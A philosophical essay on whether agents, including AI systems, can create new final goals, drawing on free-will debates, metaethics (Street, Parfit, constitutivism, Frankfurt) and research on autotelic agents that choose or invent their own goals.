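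These examples are convincing about responsibility, but they differ from the businesswoman's case in a way that matters for the origin of goals. The husband was trying to do only one thing, so his aim helps explain why the table broke rather than survived. The businesswoman was trying to do two incompatible things, so her efforts explain why she did one of them, but not why she did that one rather than the other. If two women had exactly the same past, and one stopped while the other walked on, Kane could say that each was responsible for what she did, but nothing about either woman would explain the difference.

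To answer the luck objection, Fiorello (2025) combines Kane's theory with a narrative view of personal identity. On such a view, one could say that stopping becomes the woman's own choice through the life she goes on to build around it. This might explain how she makes an end her own afterwards, but not why she took it up in the first place.

The businesswoman also had both motives before she entered the alley, so her choice settles which prevails without giving her a new final goal. Kane could say that she formed those motives partly through earlier choices of the same kind. But the motives on both sides of her first such choice must have come from somewhere else.

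### Rolling dice for a goal

A machine could get new goals from chance more directly. Suppose the library AI picks a verb at random from a list of 1,000 and an object at random from a list of 10,000, then adopts the result as a final goal. It happens to draw "protect" and "moths", one of ten million possible pairs. Nobody could have predicted this goal from what the AI valued before. But the AI's thinking had no part in selecting moths, so the case is no better than the flipped bit. If the AI used the lists because it wanted something new to do, that wish explains why it has a new goal but not why the goal is about moths.

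Randomness doesn't always take an action out of the agent's control. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, imagines a space pirate who will spare the world if you answer three questions correctly. You answer on a machine with buttons and pedals, and after each question a random quantum event determines whether you must use your hands or your feet. Nobody could have predicted your movements, but you still saved the world by knowing the answers. Chance affects only how you give each answer, whereas it determines the goal itself when the library AI draws one from the lists.

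Dennett also suggests that brains may use randomness to search for good solutions, which points to a better use for the lists. The AI could draw a thousand candidate goals, study what each would involve, and keep one only if it came to care about it. Chance would then play the same role it often plays in human lives. Moving to Lisbon gave Maria the chance to walk by the river, but she came to love the walks because she found them worth repeating. If she had moved to a mountain village, she might have come to love climbing instead.

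An AI that selected a goal this way could have made it from scratch in the modest sense, as long as its earlier goals didn't already rank the candidates. If it kept the candidate that would help most with the catalogue, it would only have found a means. In either case, it didn't choose how it responds to candidates, so the random draw doesn't end the regress.

### The first mammal

Dennett's main reply to arguments like Strawson's is that a series can begin gradually. Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett’s prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, sets out Dennett's parallel argument, which reaches the absurd conclusion that there are no mammals. Its premises are that every mammal has a mammal for a mother and that there have been only finitely many mammals. By the first premise, if there had ever been one mammal, there would have to have been infinitely many, which contradicts the second.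 But mammals evolved from other animals through many small changes, and there need not have been a sharp line between non-mammals and mammals.

Dennett thinks a choice can be "up to me" in a similar way. It comes from recent choices that were up to me, which came from earlier ones, and so on, "not to infinity, but far enough back". A newborn baby chooses nothing by standards of her own. A ten-year-old chooses a few things that way and an adult chooses many, but there is no particular day when this began. If Dennett is right, a person's choice can be fully her own even though the standards behind it were slightly less her own, and the standards behind those even less.

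Vallicella points out in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism* that we can tell the argument about mammals goes wrong because we already know mammals exist. People who doubt that anything is ultimately up to us don't grant that we have similar knowledge about choices. The parallel therefore shows that a gradual beginning is possible, but not that choices had one.

Gustafsson adds that Dennett's reply works, if at all, only against arguments that proceed through many small steps. The argument about mammals resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so even a single grain should count as one. Strawson's regress has a similar structure, but the Consequence Argument, an argument that determinism rules out free will, goes directly from the distant past to the present.

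The argument about goals can also be made directly. Before the library AI existed, it had chosen nothing. If determinism is true, the state of the world at that time and the laws of nature together imply every goal the AI has now. Its goals therefore follow from things it didn't choose, however gradually it became able to choose. If determinism is false, undetermined events may also have contributed, but then we again face Kane's problem of explaining how those events could be the AI's own doing.

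Gradual change therefore doesn't show that an agent can create a goal "from scratch" in the strict sense. Dennett agrees with Harris that ultimate authorship is an illusion, but thinks people may author their thoughts and actions in a less demanding sense. Every mammal is still a mammal even though it descends from animals that weren't. Likewise, an agent may have produced a goal by thinking even if that goal can be traced back to things the agent never chose.

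If we call a goal inherited whenever something unchosen helped cause it, then every goal is inherited. But then we could no longer use the word to distinguish between a nurse who got her concern for people in pain from her parents and Maria, who discovered the river for herself.

### When somebody planned the goal

An AI system's designers may intend it to have a particular goal, whereas genes and accidents have no intentions. A thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele helps show whether this difference matters. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, so she can work out which fertilised egg would grow into someone who will bring the event about. She assembles that egg, atom by atom, in a woman's body. It grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control. Thirty years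 later, he deliberates rationally, decides that a certain act is best and does it, just as Diana planned.

Mele uses the case to challenge compatibilists. Ernie seems not to be free or responsible because of how Diana made him. If he does not differ in any relevant way from anyone else in a deterministic universe, then nobody in that universe is free or responsible either.

Suppose Diana wants Ernie to value moths for their own sake. Suppose also that another man, Bernard, grew from an identical egg that nobody designed and has lived a life exactly like Ernie's. Both men study moths and come to love them.

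In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer argues that Diana's intentions in creating Ernie don't affect whether he is responsible as an adult. Ernie notices the same things as Bernard and thinks about them in the same way. A couple may likewise have a daughter because they want someone to love and to run the family farm, and if she does come to love farming, that love is still hers. On this view, an AI that came to value moths by studying them would have made the goal its own as much as a person could, even if its designers had hoped it would.

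*Manipulation and the Zygote Argument* rejects Mele's claim that there is no relevant difference between Ernie and ordinary people. One plausible difference is Diana's control over what Ernie comes to value. If she had wanted him to love beetles, she would have made a different egg, and he would have loved them. The couple on the farm have nothing like that control over their daughter. She will have teachers, friends and a temperament that they couldn't choose, and she may leave for the city.

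The two answers conflict less if we separate responsibility from originality. A student who proves a theorem without knowing that someone proved it a century ago may reason as well as the first person did and deserve as much credit, but her theorem isn't new. Similarly, Ernie may be fully responsible for loving moths, but he didn't make that goal from scratch, even in the modest sense, because Diana supplied it. Bernard might have made his goal from scratch in that sense. Fischer accepts in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) that responsibility depends partly on an agent's history, though he denies that Mele's case refutes compatibilism.

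Diana's case also shows that predictability is a poor test of whether a goal is new, unless we limit what the predictor may know. She could predict Bernard's love of moths from his atoms as easily as Ernie's. If that showed the goal was already implied, no goal in a deterministic universe would be new. The test should be whether the goal follows from the agent's earlier goals and standards, together with what it learns about the world. To predict Bernard from his atoms, Diana has to work through the thinking that will lead him to love moths, rather than finding that love already among his goals.

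Real AI developers lack Diana's foresight, but they have a kind of control that she gives up, because they can retrain a system whenever they dislike what it does. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes causation from control by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't steer it after firing, whereas a drone pilot can keep steering. Diana is like a gunner with perfect aim, while developers are more like the pilot.

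The library AI's makers never thought about moths, so if the AI came to value moths by studying them, it would be more like Bernard than like Ernie. If the makers had instead trained a hundred versions, watched what each came to care about and kept the one that valued moths, it would be closer to Ernie, because they would have selected the goal even though the AI thought of it first.

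## Is a goal arbitrary if nothing further justifies it?

We can ask why moths are worth protecting whether the library AI's makers chose that concern or the AI came up with it itself. The AI might answer that moths are rare, and then that losing a rare thing makes the world poorer. Eventually it will run out of reasons. Many people conclude that the goal at the end of such a series of reasons is arbitrary, but they mean different things by "arbitrary".

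### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

A goal may be arbitrary in the sense that the agent could easily have had a different one. For example, Maria would probably never have come to love walking by the river if she had moved to a mountain village. "Arbitrary" can also mean that no further reason supports having this goal rather than another. Or it can mean that the agent could replace the goal at will without losing anything she cares about.

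The rule that people drive on the right is arbitrary in all three ways. A country could have chosen the left, nothing about the right makes it better, and Sweden switched sides overnight in 1967.

Rosa's love for her son is different. If she had conceived a month later, she would have had another child and loved that one. The only reason she can give for loving this boy and not the equally charming one next door is that he is her son, and she has no further reason why that should matter so much. But she can't transfer her love to the neighbour's boy by deciding to, and she wouldn't want to if she could. So even if a goal is contingent and nothing further justifies it, the person who has it may not be able to replace it at will.

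An AI that can edit its own code may be able to replace its goal in seconds. But an AI that wants to make paperclips would lose something it cares about if it switched to staples, regardless of how it came to want paperclips or whether anything justified that goal.

### Where a series of reasons can end

In the regress of justification, each reason either depends on another or doesn't. The series must therefore go on forever, return to an earlier reason, or stop.

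Nobody can go through infinitely many reasons, though someone might be able to give another whenever we asked. Even then, each reason would only pass on support from the next one, and no reason would be the source of that support.

Circular justification has a different problem, which is that it gives nobody a reason to prefer one pair of goals to another. A politician who wants money to gain power, and power to gain money, has a reason for each goal, but someone else could defend wanting fame and followers in the same way.

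Circular justifications look more respectable when they include more beliefs, as in John Rawls's method of "reflective equilibrium", which Smith (2025) describes in *The Ethics of Agency*. We start with moral judgements about particular cases, look for a principle that supports them and test it on other cases. When the principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever we are less confident about. We also consider other people's principles and their reasons for them, and continue until everything fits. Smith objects that the method doesn't restrict what people may be confident about at the beginning. Someone who started with monstrous convictions might still have them at the end, and they would count as justified under the method.

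If the series instead stops at one goal, an opponent will ask why it may stop there. If that goal needs no reason, no other goal seems to need one either.

Yudkowsky discusses the same problem for beliefs in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, but this assumes that the future will resemble the past. Evidence doesn't tell us which assumptions to start from. Suppose we draw nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the urn's maker picked the probability of red at random between 0 and 1, the next ball is red with probability

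(3 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 4/11.

If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, the probability is

(10 − 3)/(20 − 9) = 7/11.

Yudkowsky treats no assumption as beyond question. He would examine even his most basic principles, but he would have to do so with the only mind he has, which already relies on them. He distinguishes this from ordinary circular reasoning with the example of a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet is true", followed by a false figure for the mass of a helium atom. We have no plausible explanation of how the paper could have come to match the facts. But we can explain how evolution might have produced brains that learn from experience, since animals that always expected the opposite of what had happened before would soon have died.

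Yudkowsky accepts that this explanation uses the kind of reasoning it is supposed to support. But a mind that expected every pattern to reverse could also defend its own reasoning this way, by taking its past failures as a sign that it was about to succeed. He relies on common sense to distinguish good circular arguments from bad ones, and admits that people may abuse the distinction.

Yudkowsky's answer is less helpful for goals than for beliefs. Someone with the wrong assumptions about an urn will make bad predictions, even if she is slow to learn from them. A paperclip AI could examine its goal thoroughly and never find a failed prediction that counted against wanting paperclips. He says the point of reflection is "to win", but what counts as winning depends on what an agent wants. Reflection could reveal conflicts among the AI's goals, but it would give the AI no reason to replace a consistent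 goal unless there was some fact about what is worth wanting.

### Facts about what is worth wanting

Moral realists believe there are such facts. They think a fact like the badness of agony can end the series of reasons, because it gives people a reason to avoid agony even if doing so serves no further goal.

Derek Parfit's best-known example in support of this view comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation on Tuesday than mild pain on Wednesday. He knows Tuesday's pain will be his own and he will mind it just as much when it comes. Parfit thinks this preference is plainly irrational, even though it doesn't depend on a false belief or a bad choice of means, the only faults Hume recognised.

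If Parfit is right, an agent can't defend every basic preference by pointing out that it is basic. But the example doesn't show that reason requires anyone to care about pain. The man's mistake seems to be treating similar pains differently because of the day they occur. Someone indifferent to pain on every day wouldn't make that mistake. Parfit thought such a person would also be ignoring a reason, but he needed other arguments to show that.

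The philosopher Sharon Street replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. In one version of the case, his preferences change at midnight. His earlier self plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, so they resemble two people in conflict. In the other, he stays indifferent on Tuesdays. He feels pain then without really suffering from it, like a monk who has detached himself from the pain of hot coals, so it is sensible for him to schedule an operation for a Tuesday.

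*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that the second man doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. To test him, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, after making him believe it is Wednesday so that he suffers in the ordinary way. If he chooses the suffering on Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the suffering on Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

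This is a good reply to Street's defence of the man, but it still relies on our intuition that the remaining case is irrational. Street also argues more generally against trusting such intuitions as evidence of independent facts.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. An anti-realist can agree that a person may be wrong about her reasons, for instance because she would change her mind on reflection. But an anti-realist denies that a person's reasons could be independent of everything she values or would value on reflection.

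Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. We could have thought the reverse, but creatures that neglected their young and attacked their helpers would have left few descendants. Street claims that people inherit simple tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than whole moral judgements, and she thinks chimpanzees share some of these tendencies.

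A realist has to say how this history relates to the independent truths about value. If they are unrelated, selection could have led us to the truth only by a remarkable coincidence, and most of our judgements are probably wrong. If the realist says they are related because ancestors who grasped the truth had more children, that is a scientific claim, and Street considers it a poor one. Parents who valued their children raised more of them whether or not children are objectively valuable, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation.

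Realists have several answers. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection would then have pushed us to value something that really has value, even though it didn't favour judgements because they were true. Like Yudkowsky's loop, this uses a judgement about value to support our judgements about value, and Street rejects it because it assumes the kind of judgement she has called into question. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) reports another common reply, that her argument would also refute realism about reasons for *belief*. Many people who accept that their reasons for action depend on their attitudes would not say the same of their reasons to believe in dinosaurs.

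T. M. Scanlon holds a more relaxed realism, in which truths about reasons don't have to help explain our attitudes. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that this view avoids Street's dilemma as she stated it but faces another version of it. An AI that trusted its own sense of what matters would face a similar challenge, with training in place of natural selection.

Even if we knew all the facts about value, we might still not know what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines two communities whose words for what one ought to do pick out different properties. Killing one person to save five has the first property, and letting the five die has the second. Both communities could know everything about both properties and still disagree about whether to kill the one. A realist will answer that people really ought to follow only one of these properties, but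 the communities can ask the same question about that "ought".

### Ends that come with being an agent

Constitutivists try to end the series of justifications with something no agent can reject. They hold that certain ends or norms bind every agent because being an agent involves them.

Many of them draw on Kant, who regarded the ability to set ends as part of reason. Reath, in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, develops a Kantian account of optional ends, such as learning to bake bread or having children. Reason doesn't require anyone to bake, but it does require people who are deciding whether to bake to assess the merits critically, check their judgement against other people's and reach one that is fairly stable over time. For Reath, a good reason simply is one that survives this kind of deliberation, so these requirements don't serve to detect independent facts about value. Committing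 to an end then creates an additional reason to pursue it, which lasts until the person gives up the end.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tries to derive more than a procedure. She argues that a person is drawn to baking by her nature, but that baking becomes worth doing for her only when she endorses it. If the baker treats her own choices as a source of value, she must also value her power to choose, and she must value the same power in other people. The last step is the least secure, since she might value her power of choice only because it is hers.

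Hooker and Kim's *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019) applies this approach to AI. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation, whereas an agent's reasons can also explain its action. Hooker and Kim argue that only coherent reasons can explain an action, and that ethical principles are conditions of coherence. It follows that no truly autonomous action is unethical.

Their main principle is that an agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons for an action are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. A robot that lies because deceiving people is convenient breaks this principle, because if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and they would not serve the robot's purpose. The workers who hid Anne Frank could lie to the police without breaking it, because their purpose was to avoid giving her away. The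 lie would serve that purpose even if everyone in their position told it and the police believed none of them.

An agent can't escape the principle by making its rules more specific. An ambulance crew might have a rule to use the siren for a non-urgent patient travelling from X to Y between nine and ten. That rule is too narrow to make other drivers ignore sirens. But the crew's real reason is to save time, and if every crew used its siren to save time, drivers would ignore sirens altogether.

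The problem is the claim that a liar's reasons are incoherent. He may accept that other people would be equally justified in lying, and still expect to deceive his victim because he knows most people won't lie. This explains his lie. Hooker and Kim say he has adopted a policy for everyone, but accepting that others have the same justification isn't the same as deciding that they should all lie. Their view also implies that a swindler who plans a fraud for months isn't acting autonomously.

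The principle also doesn't exclude strange goals. If everyone who wanted paperclips made paperclips, there would be more of them, so the paperclip AI's reasons satisfy the principle. Hooker and Kim have a second principle that forbids interfering with other agents' plans. This would stop the AI from taking wire that somebody else needs, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to want something better than paperclips.

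Enoch's objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) applies to constitutivism in general. Trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, but that gives you a reason to try only if you have a reason to play. Similarly, even if agency involves certain norms, we can ask why anyone should be an agent. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which does nearly everything an agent does but lacks the aims that supposedly make something an agent.

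Constitutivists reply that we can't opt out of being agents, since even asking for a reason to be an agent is something agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to opt out of an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards force her to play chess every day may have no reason to care whether she wins.

The reply is weaker still for machines, because engineers can choose what to build, even if people perhaps can't help being agents. If a shmagent can plan and act effectively, Hooker and Kim's argument wouldn't apply to it. They claim only that people can make machines ethical by making them truly autonomous, not that every powerful machine will be ethical.

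Smith has also tried to derive ethics from agency, although he defended the Humean theory of motivation in 1987. He arrives at two moral principles that an agent has to weigh against each other, one resembling a rule about how to treat people and the other a concern for good outcomes.

### Reasons inside a point of view

Street's own view is called Humean constructivism. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) describes the constructivist idea as the view that an agent's practical commitments make claims about her reasons true. If Nadia values her father's independence and knows that moving him into her house would destroy it, she has a reason not to move him, even if she hasn't noticed. Each of her values can be supported by others. But if we ask what justifies all of them together, we have removed the standards that gave the question meaning. Korsgaard,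 also a constructivist, thinks some moral conclusions follow from every possible point of view, whereas Street thinks what follows depends on what the agent happened to value at the start.

Street therefore has to accept that an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and has no inconsistent values or false beliefs, has good reason to torture them. She replies that such a person would be very unlike any human being, including the real Caligula, and that the rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop him. Her position is consistent, but many people will feel that his victims' pain also gives *him* a reason to stop, whatever he values.

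The rarity of such characters is less reassuring in the case of AI. People usually have many attachments, so a cruel person may care about something that would give him a reason to change. An AI with a single coherent goal might care about nothing that would give it such a reason.

### Love that needs no reason

Frankfurt thinks justification can stop without a fact about value or a norm of agency. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he argues that parents' love makes their children matter to them in the way they do, and that this love doesn't depend on first judging the children valuable. He adds that love isn't under our direct control. Rosa may be physically able to abandon her son, but she can't bring herself to want to. Her love gives her a final end without needing a prior reason, and because she can't drop it at will, it isn't arbitrary in the way a traffic rule is.

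Fehige similarly holds that acting rationally is essentially looking after the things that are dear to us. Something can be dear to a person when he isn't thinking about it, as a plumber's children are while he repairs a tap. Fehige also suggests asking what would please someone when she is sober, awake and calm. He can then disregard an enthusiasm she has only because of a drug, without appealing to a further goal.

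However, people can calmly love a tyrant or a racist cause. Frankfurt accepts that we can love something we know to be bad and may then have reason to resist our love, but he thinks that reason must come from something else we care about. A person who loved only the tyrant would have no such reason, so Frankfurt's view has the same difficulty with Caligula as Street's. His view is also better at explaining why we keep our ends than why they would be good ones to have.

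### Would a clear-sighted agent give up a groundless goal?

Suppose Frankfurt is right and an agent comes to see that nothing further justifies what it cares about. Totschnig expects a general intelligence to drop a goal once it considers it groundless. Thomas Nagel's essay *The Absurd* (1971) gives some reasons to doubt this.

Nagel argues that not every action needs a further justification outside a person's life. It makes sense to take an aspirin for a headache or to stop a child from touching a hot stove, and the reasons can stop there. He makes this point at the start, while rejecting bad arguments that life is meaningless. Another of these arguments is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He answers that if this is so, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then.

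Nagel thinks life is absurd for a different reason. People take their lives seriously, but they can always step back and see everything they are serious about as open to doubt. They then can't justify their concerns without relying on those same concerns, yet they keep them. A mouse avoids absurdity only because it can't step back. Nagel argues that if nothing matters, then that doesn't matter either, so he recommends irony rather than despair or defiance.

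An agent needs some standard to have a reason to give up a groundless goal. Suppose it accepts the rule that it should drop every goal that lacks a further justification. If something justifies the rule, then not everything is groundless, and whatever justifies the rule might justify other things too. If nothing justifies the rule, the agent should drop it as well, and then has no reason to drop anything else. The order could matter, because an agent that examined the rule last might already have dropped every other goal, and would then have no reason to take them up again.

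An agent may still lose interest in a goal it considers groundless, as a nun might when she loses her faith. This change depends on how the agent's mind works and doesn't follow from groundlessness alone.

### Discovered, built in, constructed or found

The four positions would describe the library AI's new concern for moths differently. They also disagree about how it could have gone wrong.

| Position | What the AI has done | How it could be mistaken |
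|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Discovered that moths are worth protecting | Moths may not be worth protecting |
| Constitutivism | Adopted an optional end within limits built into agency | Its reasons may break a rule that binds every agent |
| Humean constructivism | Worked out what its existing attitudes support | It may have reasoned badly from those attitudes |
| Frankfurt's view | Found that it cares about moths | It may be wrong about what it cares about |

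Discovering that moths have worth could give the AI a goal from scratch in the modest sense, because their worth needn't follow from anything it valued before. Even if the AI already had the broad goal of pursuing whatever is worthwhile, it wouldn't know from that goal what to protect until it made the discovery.

If constitutivists are right, the AI had every end that agency requires as soon as it became an agent, so only its optional ends could be new. A goal that Humean constructivists can derive from the AI's existing attitudes isn't created from scratch even in the modest sense, though those attitudes may leave several options open, as Nadia's did.

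On Frankfurt's view, the AI's concern could be entirely new and entirely its own. But if the AI simply found that it cared, its thinking may have contributed no more to the goal than in the flipped-bit case. We would have to know whether studying the moths led it to care.

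## Can a machine built to set its own goals create a new final one?

Engineers have built many machines that choose their own goals, so we can study real cases instead of an imaginary library AI. These machines, called autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "end"), are learning systems that invent, choose and practise goals nobody assigned to them. To tell whether any of those goals is both new and final, we have to look at how the machines get them.

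### How an autotelic agent chooses a goal

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys the early systems. It defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates of a point in a maze, and R is a function that measures the agent's progress towards it. For example, R might equal 1 if the agent comes within a centimetre of the point and 0 otherwise.

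An autotelic agent has a goal space, the set of goals it can represent, and a generator that proposes goals from it. The agent observes its situation, picks a proposed goal and tries to achieve it. It then scores the attempt with R and adjusts its behaviour to score better next time. Many agents also learn from a failed attempt by changing its goal afterwards. If a robot aimed for the door and ended up at the window, it can treat the attempt as successful practice at reaching the window.

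Many goals in a large goal space are trivial or impossible, so the agent needs a drive that ranks the goals it proposes. Some agents favour outcomes they have rarely reached. Others favour goals of medium difficulty, or goals on which they are making progress.

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic even if it only chooses among goals. In most of the systems they reviewed, engineers had fixed the set of possible goals and the tests of success in advance. The label can also depend on where we draw the agent's boundary. Agent57, a program that plays video games, selects at the start of each episode how much weight to give to the game's own rewards and how much to curiosity. Its makers didn't describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the selecting mechanism as part of the agent. Redrawing a boundary doesn't create a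 goal, so we can learn little from the label about where an agent's goals came from.

### Choosing by learning progress

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use learning progress to guide a language-model agent in a simulated world made of text. The agent estimates its present chance of achieving goal g, C_now(g), and the chance that an earlier version of itself had, C_past(g). Its absolute learning progress is

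ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_past(g)|.

The agent usually picks goals in proportion to their ALP, but occasionally picks one at random. Suppose a robot in a playroom has five goals and chooses among them this way, picking at random one time in five.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | ALP | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 4% |
| Call a coin toss correctly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 4% |
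| Stack two blocks | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 52% |
| Stack five blocks | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Throw a ball into a bin | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 28% |

The ALPs add up to 0.5, so the robot picks two-block stacking with probability 0.8 × 0.3/0.5 + 0.2/5 = 0.52. It also returns fairly often to throwing, because the formula counts losing a skill the same as gaining one. A robot that preferred medium difficulty might keep predicting coin tosses forever, since it would always be right about half the time.

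Suppose the robot learns to stack two blocks 95% of the time and stops improving. The ALP of stacking falls to zero. As in the supermarket test, the robot hardly ever stacks blocks once doing so brings no more progress. During an attempt, only the position of the blocks affects the robot's score, so the goal briefly works like a final one. But the robot has no lasting interest in stacked blocks, whereas Kate still cared about surgery after she had settled on a career.

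Engineers could make the robot's goals last longer, for example by adding 0.01 to a goal's score for every session the robot has spent on it. After 30 sessions of stacking, the goal would score 0.30 even without any progress, so the robot would often return to it, much as Allport's banker still longed for the sea. Stacking would last because of a rule the engineers chose, though they didn't choose stacking itself, and the robot's own thinking would play no part in making it last.

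Gaven and colleagues' agent gets all its goals from the researchers, who gave it an initial set and added more during training. They also chose the formula for ALP, which the agent cannot revise. In some older systems that Colas and colleagues describe, the goal generator also learns, and it is rewarded for proposing goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. It can change which goals it proposes, but not how they are scored.

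### When a language model proposes the goals

A language model can propose any goal it can put into words, so it doesn't need a list to choose from. In *HERAKLES* (2025), however, a language model selects from goals that already come with tests of success. In *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025), one language-model agent explores an environment and writes tasks based on what it finds, but those tasks serve to train a second agent.

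Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let a small language model set its own tasks and carry them out. Over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker and a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The researchers note that such tasks are common in the model's training data. The agent looked through its files only if the prompt encouraged it to explore, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. When it failed to record that it had finished a task, it tended to set itself the same task again. The researchers suspect that the model had no training in generating tasks, and they expect such training to help.

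*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models also chose goals differently from people. In its experiment, players choose which of six potions to brew and try to discover its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contain hidden clues to others. After some practice, players have 144 free choices of potion, then a surprise test on all six. The 175 human players earned nothing extra for learning recipes, but they gradually explored, each in their own way. Most of the five models either kept using one solution they had found or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The experiment offered only six goals, so it is better evidence about how models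 choose goals than about whether they can invent them.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave more recent models much more freedom. They put 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. Each agent could walk, jump and climb, and there were twelve cubes, a rock and a ring to carry, stack and throw. The agents had no task or score. Each island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes.

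The agents built towers, climbed hills and bowled the rock at cubes they had arranged as pins. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to circle it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Another drew a figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time for a shape it hadn't made yet. A third reviewed its record of 50 juggling catches, found that the cube had never really left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

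The agents also learned things that helped when the researchers later set them tasks. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point within an hour, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. Deleting a technique from an agent's notes could remove the corresponding skill.

The juggler gained nothing outside the game by cancelling its record, which suggests it was juggling for the sake of juggling. But a model trained on human writing has also learned how a conscientious juggler would behave, and it may have been imitating one. Cloos and colleagues claim only that the behaviour has the marks of play, and leave open what mechanism produces it.

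The content of the games was partly new. People invented bowling, and the hopping game resembles children's games of "the floor is lava", but nobody had given the agent that particular challenge. It is less clear that the agents supplied the drive behind their games. Each of the 13 had a file that described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The agent could revise its notes on what it had learned, but the character file ended with an instruction not to modify it. The researchers also ran five agents without this file and with a shorter prompt. That comparison can separate the file's influence from that of the model's training, but the agents chose neither the file nor the training.

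### Inventing games for a child's bedroom

People also invent goals when they play. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) built a model of how people do this. They showed participants a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and asked each to propose a game that one person could play there for points. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program. Each program takes a record of what the player did and returns a score, so it does the same job as R in an autotelic agent.

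The participants relied on common sense. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls. They also reused many ideas, and the five most common building blocks of the programs accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences. But 63 of the 126 different building blocks appeared only once, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign of creativity.

Their model evaluates a game g with a fitness function,

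f(g) = θ · φ(g),

where φ(g) lists 89 features of the program, such as its size and whether any of its conditions are redundant, and θ gives each feature a weight. The researchers made damaged copies of the human games by replacing random parts of the programs, and the model learned weights that gave the originals higher scores than the copies. An evolutionary search then invented new games. It sorted games into niches according to their main ingredients, changed an existing game or combined two of them, and kept the result if its niche was empty or if it had a higher score than the game already there.

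Another 100 people rated human and machine-made games for seven qualities on five-point scales. Machine-made games from niches that also contained human games did about as well as the human ones, with no statistically significant difference for any quality. Those from niches without human games did worse, trailing the human games by an estimated 1.40 for seeming human-made, 1.02 for being fun to play and 1.04 for being easy to understand. For machine-made games from the shared niches, the gaps were 0.20, 0.14 and practically zero. These results don't prove that the games from shared niches were as good as the human ones, since raters often disagreed and the study could have missed a small difference.

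Games with higher fitness scores from the model seemed more fun and more human-made to raters, but less creative. When games differed more from the human examples, their rules sometimes worked against their purpose. One game required the player to throw golf balls into a bin but deducted four points for each one that landed there.

The model writes games but never plays them. Each program specifies a goal, sometimes a new one, but the model doesn't have any of these goals. Someone could install one of the programs as the R of an autotelic agent, which would then pursue a goal that another machine had written and that the agent had no part in choosing.

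### Exploring a space and transforming it

The philosopher Margaret Boden's book *The Creative Mind* (1990) offers a way to describe what is new in these cases. Boden uses the term "conceptual space" for the set of ideas that a style or system of rules allows. A composer who writes another waltz explores an existing space. Arnold Schoenberg transformed the space when he dropped the rule that a piece should have a home key, because people could then write music that the old rules had excluded.

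The playroom robot only explores, since it chooses from a list of five goals. Davidson and colleagues' model explores a much larger space and can write games that no participant thought of, but only in a language its designers made to describe things like throwing and stacking. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program of this kind.

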